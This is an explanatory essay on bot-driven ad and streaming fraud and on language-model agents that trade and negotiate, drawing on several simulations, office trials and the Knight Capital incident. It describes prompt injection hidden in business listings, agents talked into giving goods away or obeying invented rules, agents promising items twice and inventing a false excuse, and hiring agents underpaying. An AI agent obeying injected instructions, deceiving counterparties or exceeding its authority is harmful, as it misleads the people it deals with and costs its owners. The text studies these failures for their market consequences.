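The 2018 indictment covers two schemes, known as Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"). In each, a company posed as an advertising network, and other networks paid it to place ads on publishers' sites. According to prosecutors, its computers instead opened mostly blank pages under the addresses of well-known publishers, offered the space at auction, and loaded the winning ads where nobody would see them.

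Methbot ran on rented servers in data centres, so its programmers had to make the servers look like home computers. They registered leased IP addresses as if they belonged to household internet customers, and simulated mouse movements, clicks and logins. In October 2014 one of the programmers noted that videos had to be "clicked on and watched for 60-90 seconds", because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views.

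3ve had less to fake because it used malware to control computers in real homes and businesses. It loaded web pages in hidden browsers, so the computers' owners noticed nothing. In May 2018, an infected computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an ad for a nonprofit hospital in nearby West Islip, but no one saw the ad.

| | Methbot | 3ve |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
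| Computers | More than 1,900 rented servers | More than 1.7 million infected computers at one time |
| Publishers' domains imitated | More than 5,000 | More than 86,000 |
| Money | Advertisers paid more than $7 million | Operators received more than $29 million from January 2016 to May 2017 |

Methbot's operators kept daily accounts. On one day in October 2016, they recorded more than 442 million requests for bids, 16 million fake views and $56,000 in revenue. Fewer than 4 percent of the requests led to a view, and each view earned about a third of a cent on average. The operators had leased over 650,000 IP addresses. If all of them were in use, each accounted for an average of about 25 views that day, which would not look odd for a household.

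That same month, Aleksandr Zhukov, who led Methbot, discovered that an American security company's software did not flag his traffic as fraudulent. He called the scheme "magnificent". On 20 December, researchers at a New York security company exposed the scheme in a white paper, and the operators deleted more than 120,000 emails.

3ve lasted until Malaysian police arrested one of its alleged leaders in October 2018. The FBI then took over 31 internet domains used by 3ve and a second botnet, with help from Google, the detection company White Ops and others (US Department of Justice, *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*).

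Zhukov maintained that his business was "absolutely legal", according to The Record, but a jury in Brooklyn convicted him of fraud and money laundering in May 2021. That November a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493. CyberScoop's *Aleksandr Zhukov, self-described ‘king of fraud,’ is sentenced to 10 years* reported that two associates had pleaded guilty by then.

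According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, Zhukov kept 75 percent of the proceeds, or more than $4.8 million. That implies total proceeds of at least $6.4 million, which is consistent with advertisers having paid a little over $7 million before intermediaries took their fees.

### How much advertising is fake?

BuzzFeed News reported an estimate that ad fraudsters would steal $19 billion across the industry in 2018. Methbot and 3ve together account for about $36 million over several years, less than 0.2 percent of that estimate. Most fraud may never reach a court, or the estimate may be much too high, and it's impossible to tell which from these cases.

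Even figures for a single scheme can differ widely. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* puts Methbot's sales at $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate advertisers would have lost the full $7 million within three days, but the scheme ran for more than two years. The lower figure is also over fifty times what the operators recorded for their October day, and intermediaries' fees are unlikely to explain the gap. MediaPost attributes its account to the Justice Department, but the department's announcement of the sentence contains no such figure.

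Counts of ad requests are a poor guide to losses. White Ops said 3ve generated 3 to 12 billion requests a day. If 3ve had earned as much per request as Methbot did on that October day, it would have made between $380,000 and $1.5 million daily, but the revenue in the indictment averages about $56,000 a day. White Ops may have counted parts of 3ve that prosecutors did not charge, and its figure may describe a busier period, but most requests evidently earned nothing.

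Measuring the fraud directly is also difficult, because the result depends on how many bots the detection software misses. Suppose a program flags 5 percent of views as automated, including 2 percent of all human views by mistake. If it catches 90 percent of the bots, then:

true share = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 3.4 percent

If the detector catches only 30 percent of bots, because fraudsters have tested their bots against it, the true bot share is about 10.7 percent. The advertiser sees the same 5 percent in both cases.

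Companies that sell detection software also benefit commercially if advertisers believe that fraud is common across the industry but rare among the companies' own customers. An estimate deserves more trust if it comes from an auditor or academic researcher who has nothing to sell and publishes the test and its error rates. An old figure such as the $19 billion is weak evidence of fraud levels today, regardless of who produced it.

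### Songs without listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots as an audience for recorded music. Nobody had to bid for his listeners, because streaming services pay royalties by formula. As the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) explains, a service generally puts a percentage of its revenue into a pool, which rights holders share in proportion to their streams:

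payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams

Suppose the pool is $1 million and real listeners stream songs 200 million times. A musician with 2 million streams receives $10,000. If somebody adds 10 million fake streams, the musician's share drops to about $9,524, and the owner of the bots receives about $47,600. The service pays out $1 million either way, so it can't detect the fraud from its costs.

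In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of what his 1,040 accounts could earn. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, they would earn $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. That is $95 a month per account, far more than a subscription costs. Prosecutors said he later had as many as 10,000 active accounts and spent $1.3 million of the royalties on debit cards to pay for them.

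Too many streams of one song would attract attention, so Smith needed a very large catalogue. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of machine-made songs. In a February 2019 contract, Smith agreed to pay the company $2,000 a month or 15 percent of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The supplier told him the songs were not music but "instant music". Smith gave the files randomly generated titles and artist names, including "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calorie Screams".

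In early 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a stream. If he had 200,000 songs, each would have averaged 20,000 streams over five years, or about eleven a day.

The companies involved noticed signs of fraud. A distributor, which delivers musicians' recordings to the streaming services, warned Smith about one song in March 2018. That October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it would remove his music. By March 2019 he was working with another distributor, which passed on a similar accusation from a streaming service. Smith denied everything and demanded proof. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the nonprofit that collects some of the royalties for American songwriters, stopped paying him. His representatives told the collective that a human had written all the songs.

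In April 2023, Smith's bots played his songs 80.9 million times through family plans on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million family-plan streams for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. Prosecutors used this comparison to show the scale of the fraud, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). It exaggerates how popular Smith would have looked overall, because it counts only family-plan streams and he deliberately used family plans, which cost less per user. At 636 songs a day each, about 4,200 accounts would be enough to produce the 80.9 million streams.

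Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026. On 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64 and spend two years under supervision after his release. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties. By the time he was sentenced, prosecutors estimated that he had earned over $14 million in total, more than $8 million of it fraudulently, according to Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026).

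Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years. Smith's lawyers wanted him to avoid prison and argued that the fraud had hardly affected any artists, which prosecutors and music industry groups disputed (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The royalty formula partly supports both sides, because the fraud took millions of dollars from other rights holders but so little from each that few could have noticed.

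### Ordinary prices and false quantities

A price limit would stop a textbook from reaching $23.7 million, but it would not have stopped any of these schemes, because every fake view and stream had an ordinary price. Methbot's operators earned about a third of a cent per view, and Smith earned slightly less per stream. An advertiser can limit its losses by capping its total spending, but a cap does not show who watched the ads.

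Only some of the quantities showed signs of fraud. Each of Smith's songs had a modest number of streams, but an account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. An advertiser whose ads appeared on Methbot's faked newspaper pages could have asked the newspaper how many of those ads its own site had shown, and the answer would have been none.

Unlike the price of *The Making of a Fly*, which nobody planned, Zhukov's and Smith's schemes were meant to deceive. But the advertisers' bots and the royalty calculations worked much like the repricers. They correctly applied their rules to numbers from other programs, without checking those numbers against what real people were doing.

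Automated ad views can also happen by accident. If a shop's bot opens a rival's page in an ordinary browser to read a price, the page may auction its ad space as usual. An advertiser then pays for an ad view by a bot, although nobody has committed fraud. An estimate that counts all automated views as fraud would include this view.

Intent matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. A seller who adds a price ceiling can expect it to keep working because the rival's repricer isn't designed to get around it, but fraudsters adapt to each new control. Over about four months, 3ve's operators checked more than 9.7 million IP addresses to see which ones security companies had flagged. When streaming services tightened their rules in 2018, Smith wrote to his partners, "We need to get a TON of songs fast".

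## Language-model agents that bargain with one another

Misleading a repricer or an advertiser's bot requires feeding it false data. A language-model agent also reads sentences, so anyone who can write to it can try to change what it does.

If a seller set a minimum of $50 for a bicycle, a Kasbah agent would refuse $40 however often a buyer offered it, because the minimum was a number in its program. If the minimum is only a sentence in a language-model agent's instructions, a buyer can claim that the owner has already agreed to $40, that the brakes are faulty, or that the site's rules require a discount. The agent has no fixed procedure for deciding which of these claims are true, and it may accept the $40.

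Negotiating in natural language creates two other problems. An agent that writes its own messages can misstate what its principal wants or owns. And because a language model can always produce another reply, two agents can keep talking when they have nothing left to settle. Useful negotiations can also run long. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

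Companies already use such agents. The same paper reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) counts over 150 organisations that have adopted A2A, a Google standard that lets agents contact one another. Neither figure measures how often agents bargain with each other rather than with people. Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations, and the rest from Anthropic's offices and one newsroom.

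### Ordering dinner in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets with an agent on each side of every sale. One market sold Mexican food and another sold contractors' services. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches, gets a list of names and short descriptions, and writes to the restaurants it picks. The restaurants' agents answer questions and send proposals with prices, and the customer's agent pays for one. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

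A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement:

benefit = value of the order (if it meets every requirement, otherwise 0) − price paid

An order is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer. If the dishes cost $20 on average, the order is worth $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant with everything the customer wants gives a benefit of $22, while paying $18 at one without live music gives a loss of $18.

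When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but those based on the leading commercial models of 2025 still did better than a customer who simply picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that anyone can download, sometimes stopped before paying or kept buying without any apparent criteria.

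When the list of search results grew from three to a hundred in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this did not improve its customers' results.

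Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive first. Agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In most cases, the third proposal almost never won. The researchers estimated the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market.

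Taking the first offer hurts a customer only if a better one would have followed. In a companion test of the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in this test, it shows that agents tend to take the first offer, but not that customers lose by it. When better offers do arrive later, a restaurant could gain more from a faster agent than from lower prices. Offering first is an advantage here, unlike on eBay, where bidders often did better by bidding last.

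The researchers also let some businesses lie in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, in which the description hides text that looks like an instruction to the agent. A basic version told agents always to choose the restaurant, and a stronger one announced an emergency and named rivals that agents must not contact.

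Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, though the emergency message had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. When the customers' agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. The last two, both small open models, also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. Qwen3-14B rarely managed to pay any business, so it rarely paid a dishonest one.

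These scores are from 2024 and 2025 models, so they will soon be out of date, but the tendency to take early offers may last longer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, from July 2026, describes leading models that fixate on the bids they already have instead of looking into other buyers.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents bargained over employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude, the company's language model, interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in the office's chat system for a week, and their owners could not approve or stop a deal. In the Media Lab's 1996 trial, which used play money, people kept adjusting their agents.

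The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The owners then met and exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one led to real exchanges. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The participants did not know about this difference.

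Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price gap may exist partly because Opus agents found better opportunities.

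The participants mostly did not notice the difference of two or three dollars per item between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. They also compared their results from all four versions without seeing the models' names. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A larger survey might have found a modest preference.

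Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled over a bicycle in that voice.

Two purchases looked like obvious mistakes. In one, an agent bought its owner exactly the snowboard he already had. The agent had guessed his taste correctly, and the purchase was an error from his point of view only because the agent lacked information. The interviews took less than ten minutes and may not have covered what he owned, and the rules did not let the agent ask him before buying, when a single question would have prevented the duplicate.

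The other purchase was a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which the seller's agent had advertised as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". The buyer, Mikaela, had told her agent to get itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for the balls, so this purchase was not an error. The two purchases would look equally strange in a list of transactions, and a reader could distinguish them only by seeing the owners' instructions.

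In a third exchange, an agent invented an excuse. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog, it apologised for replying late and said it had been busy moving into a new home, apparently imitating a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, and the visit went ahead as agreed. A similar invention in a sale could have misled a buyer about the goods or committed the agent's owner to something untrue.

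All the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and they had little reason to cheat. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits from evidence that the more expensive one is worth having. The size of the gap between these two models will soon be out of date, but owners will probably still struggle to notice such gaps because a person can learn so little from a finished deal.

### The office shop and the people who talked it round

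In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office with help from Andon Labs. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Anthropic published results from the first phase in June 2025. In that phase, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost.

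In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare. Customers could still talk the agent into things, however:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop agent and a second agent that supervised it were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
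- When someone reported shoplifting, the shop agent began negotiating to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. The shop agent believed it, and after a further suggestion it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

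The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the shop agent for about three weeks from mid-November 2025. The newspaper reported that the business ended up bankrupt, in an account that To Vima also carried. FlowingData quotes a passage in which one editor invented a company rule and told the agent to stop charging for goods, and all prices dropped to zero. In another passage, quoted by NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, the agent orders a live fish and gives away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes".

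The newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, but *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) put it at more than $1,000.

The AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause of the newsroom incident and the outcome as unintentional, which describes only the agent's side. The reporters knew they were testing it, and several set out to get things for free. The losses are therefore good evidence that a determined customer can persuade an agent to drop its prices, but weak evidence of what would happen with ordinary shoppers. They also involved no other agent, so a single easily persuaded program dealing with people would have lost the same money.

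### The shop agent and its supervisor

The second phase of Project Vend also produced a record of two agents working together over a long period. Anthropic had added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and stop the shop agent from being too generous. The two talked in their own chat channel.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half. But the supervisor refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20 percent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a refund costs it all $10, so the shop can give away more money even as discounts fall. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its supervisor.

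Employees sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had been chatting all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent claimed sales prospects across four continents for a business that ran a few vending machines. Each reply prompted another, and neither agent had a rule for ending the conversation, just as neither program pricing *The Making of a Fly* had one for stopping the price rise. The chats wasted computing time but do not seem to have led to any sales or purchases. Anthropic eventually stopped them with firmer instructions.

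Anthropic attributes the weak supervision to both agents using the same underlying model and so having the same blind spots. The onion contract fits this explanation, since the supervisor praised a plan it should have questioned. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, did better, probably because its job was clearly separate.

The most useful change was a fixed procedure that made the shop agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic altered the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much any one change contributed. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that the agent was really good with a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things at once.

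### BazaarBench: promising the same item twice

In *BazaarBench*, published in October 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues followed failures through a simulated second-hand market where 100 agents bought and sold items copied from real eBay listings. A trader who cheats or makes a mistake in such a market harms someone else, so it matters how far the effects reach.

They recorded each failure in stages. Suppose a seller's agent has a phone in good condition. The agent may consider calling it "like new", then try to post that claim. If the platform accepts the listing, the failure has reached other traders. A buyer may then make an offer based on the claim, and if the sale is completed, the failure is complete.

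The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, one each with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. All the agents had instructions to be truthful, to list only what they owned and to protect personal information. Added together, the three markets give these totals:

| Failure | Attempts | Reached other traders | Carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising one item to several buyers | 388 | 353 | 350 |
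| Confirming a sale too early | 771 | 569 | 458 |
| Listing an item the seller does not have | 318 | 292 | 82 |
| Sharing private details or leaving the platform | 2,889 | 2,832 | 133 |
| Overstating an item's condition | 21 | 21 | 2 |
| Making unsupported claims about reputation | 297 | 282 | 0 |

Almost every double promise that reached a buyer ended with both buyers confirming the purchase. This is partly because of how the simulation works. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, which is realistic for sales arranged by message. But no goods change hands in the simulation, so two buyers can both confirm the purchase of one tablet. On a real site, the second buyer would receive nothing and complain.

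Buyers' agents also had little chance of detecting a problem. They could inspect an item when they met the seller, but the inspection returned a value stored with the listing instead of checking the seller's stock. Wang and colleagues later audited the sales and rejected 1,422 in which the item was missing or worse than described. In 1,407 of these, the inspection had matched the listing. In one set of runs, inspections showed 38 items to be worse than the seller had claimed, and buyers cancelled 31 of those sales. The high completion figures are therefore better evidence of a weak platform check than of careless buyers.

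The researchers next copied each market and had one of five models run 20 of the market's agents for another week. They did this with each of three sets of instructions, for 45 runs in total. With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

In the second set, the agents also had to make at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three. Attempts at double promises rose from 71 to 107, but agreed deals also rose, from 1,457 to 1,921, so attempts per hundred deals increased only from about 4.9 to 5.6. Much of the extra harm came from agents making more deals with the same fault. The share of the agents' own purchases affected by a seller's false listing or double promise also rose, from 14 to 19 percent.

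In the third set, the agents were told to exploit other traders, for example by selling things they did not have. The share of sellers' deals that went through with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent. It rose from 13.9 to 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 19.7 to 41.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only from 13.1 to 16.2 percent for GPT-5.5. A platform that watched only its completion rate would hardly have noticed the change, because that rate fell only from 86 to 83 percent.

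Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from sales of items that the sellers had never owned. Cheating was profitable almost entirely because buyers could not check the goods. When the researchers assumed that inspections worked and buyers refused bad goods, agents earned $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with instructions to cheat.

Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions once, and used a language model to judge some of the failures. They present the figures as measurements of their simulation, not as estimates of fraud on any real site. The comparison between models may be out of date within months, but others can repeat it because the researchers published the saved markets.

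### Diagon: agents that pay one another for work

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied a market where buyers can examine what they have bought, unlike buyers in BazaarBench, but may misjudge it. The market had 25 agents, five running on each of five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM 4.7 Flash. The agents hired each other for jobs such as data analysis and document editing.

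Each agent received tasks from its principal and had to pass them on. The other agents submitted secret bids, and the winner did the work. The contract guaranteed the winner half of its bid, and the hiring agent decided how much of the other half to pay. If the winner had bid $10, it could receive anything from $5 to $10. The hiring agent's principal paid it the same reward either way, so it could keep more money by finding fault with the work.

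With trade, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when agents did their own tasks, and wealth was more evenly spread. But 14 percent of adequate work earned less than 95 percent of the winning bid. Agents recognised excellent work and complete failures, but payment for mediocre work had little to do with its quality.

One can't tell from the payments alone whether a hiring agent misjudged the work or cheated. The poster sellers Trod and GB eye had the same difficulty telling mistakes from cheating with each other's repricers, and they settled it by email. The agents in Diagon relied on records of past payments and often traded back and forth with the same partners. Agents that paid more fully tended to end up richer, though this doesn't prove that fair payment was the cause.

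Liu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, running each version ten times. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce payment problems. Showing each agent which model it was dealing with had the largest effect. Agents began to favour others running the same model, and trade between different models fell sharply, with no expected gain in quality or wealth. A rule that replaced unsuccessful agents six times as fast made both the work and the agents' finances worse.

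These results come from one combination of tasks and models. Stronger models may be better at judging mediocre work, so the 14 percent figure could soon be out of date. The hiring agent's incentive to underpay would remain, because it comes from the contract.

### Which rules protect honest traders?

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared several ways of dealing with outright cheats. In their July study, 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore earned 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points.

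An agent that accepted a swap could take the goods and deliver nothing. The researchers told every agent that it had no duty to cooperate and should maximise its own score. From round 51 they added programs that always cheated, first 4, then 8 and finally 16. The table gives the average honest agent's total score after 200 rounds.

| Rule added to the market | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
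| Mediation | If both traders agree to use it, software carries out the swap and neither can cheat | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop partners who cheat and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends suspicious agents | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays 6 points | 1,130 |
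| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 point to file, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Private fines | An agent can pay 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Four of the seven rules led to worse results than having no rules. Contracts required several steps, and agents often refused or ignored them, so trade fell to 2,717 swaps, compared with 12,563 when agents could only exchange messages. Agents also broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due. Mediation was free, took one step, and made cheating impossible instead of punishing it afterwards.

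Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with language-model agents instructed to cheat, and tried six versions of the instructions. The most harmful version combined tempting offers with gossip. An attacker would mention a swap that an agent could look up, then add that the partner was saving its best deals for somebody else, which the agent could not check. This version lowered the honest agents' score by 13.3 percent. Swaps between honest agents fell by more than a quarter in the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived.

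The researchers ran each rule and each attack only once. Their first and crudest attack raised the honest agents' score by 14 percent, supposedly because the attackers gave them more chances to trade. If the score can move that far in the wrong direction in one run, a 13 percent fall might also be partly chance. Mediation's lead is large enough to be worth testing again with other models, but the order of the rules in the middle of the table is much less certain.

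### Old failures and new ones

Several of these failures also occurred with rule-based bots:

| Failure | With rule-based bots | With language-model agents | Where the newer case occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs react to each other without a stopping rule | *The Making of a Fly* | All-night chats between shop agent and supervisor | Office shop |
| Separate commitments add up to more than the principal has | Kasbah guests who overspent | One item promised to several buyers | Simulation |
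| Speed counts for more than the quality of an offer | Races to trade first on blockchains | Acceptance of the first proposal | Simulation |
| A program acts on false information | Spoofed orders, nonexistent delivery charges | Fake awards and invented company rules | Simulation and newsroom |
| Prices rise although nobody told the programs to collude | Learning programs that punish price cuts | Pricing agents that avoid price wars | Simulation |

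*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) says that language-model trading agents inherit and amplify herding, the tendency of traders to copy one another.

Outsiders can now cause some of these failures more easily. The futures trader Navinder Sarao used a modified trading program and very large false orders to mislead other traders, while the newsroom editor needed only a made-up rule and a chat window. Unlike repricers, language-model agents can also invent facts about their owners, as in the conversation about the dog.

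Another new danger is a message that makes an agent pass it on to other agents, like a computer worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* lists published attacks of this kind on multi-agent systems, but the marketplace studies above did not test for them. No false claim in Project Deal or Project Vend is known to have spread from agent to agent through a whole market. The closest example is in BazaarBench, where a seller who promised the same tablet twice could leave several buyers with a claim to it.

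## Limits, pauses and other controls on interacting bots

Price limits and spending caps are the easiest controls to apply because a bot's owner can set them without anyone else's consent. Platforms can also halt trading between bots, even when the owners don't know each other. Communities and governments decide who may run a bot and who is liable for any harm it causes.

### What an owner can limit

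A price floor usually starts from costs. If a seller pays $6.00 for a book and $3.00 for postage, and the marketplace keeps 15 percent of the price, the seller breaks even when:

0.85 × price = $9.00, so price ≈ $10.59

A ceiling is harder to choose, because a rare book may fetch far more than it cost. The owner can instead limit how fast the price changes, which doesn't require knowing what the book is worth. The two programs that priced *The Making of a Fly* raised its price by about 26.8% a day. If the increases began at $134.97, a rule that stopped one of the programs whenever a price had more than doubled within a week would have taken effect on the third day, at about $275.

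A spending cap has to include money a bot has promised as well as money it has paid. Suppose a buying bot with a $100 cap has spent $60 and has $70 in bids waiting for an answer. If the cap covers only payments, the bot may end up spending $130. Some guests at the Media Lab's 1996 trial overspent in much this way.

Limits also fail if they depend on the same software they are meant to restrain. When RepricerExpress sent out its one-penny prices, the sellers' minimum prices were inside the faulty service. A separate check, such as a minimum price that the marketplace enforces, can still work when the repricer fails.

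### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, had limits, warning messages and people watching its systems on 1 August 2012, but none of them stopped a program that was losing about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The program was a router that split customers' orders to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. That week Knight was installing new code in place of an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

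On the eighth server, the setting therefore switched on Power Peg. That function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program without testing Power Peg again. As a result, the server kept sending orders to the exchanges for customers whose orders were already complete.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

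| What Knight had in place | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | Exceeding the limit did not block any orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy |
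| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |

If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the market opened, but the account combined positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

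The engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router first would have limited the loss even if the engineers had needed all day to find the cause.

A simple quantity check would also have worked. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the router should never buy more than 1,000 for that order. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison requires no judgement about prices or what other firms' bots are doing.

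Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

According to SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule dates from November 2010, so the law already required the controls that Knight lacked.

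*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) treats Knight as an example of algorithms interacting badly. But most of the damage came from one firm's broken router, so the case is better evidence about how to stop a bot than about how bots interact. The router did affect other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight made more than half of all trades.

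Chiodo and Müller suggest that an automatic shutoff at $1 million of trades per minute could have saved the company. That threshold is probably too low. The router normally handled at least 1 percent of US share trading. If that trading was roughly $200 billion a day, the router handled at least $2 billion, or about $5 million a minute, so the shutoff would have triggered during normal trading. A limit based on the router's usual volume, or on the size of the customers' orders, would be more practical.

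Stopping a bot can also cause problems. When a repricer stops, its last price stays on the page, so a useful stop switch must also take the offer off sale. On an exchange, many bots stopping at once can do more harm than one bot continuing, as in the 2010 flash crash.

### How US exchanges limit sudden price moves

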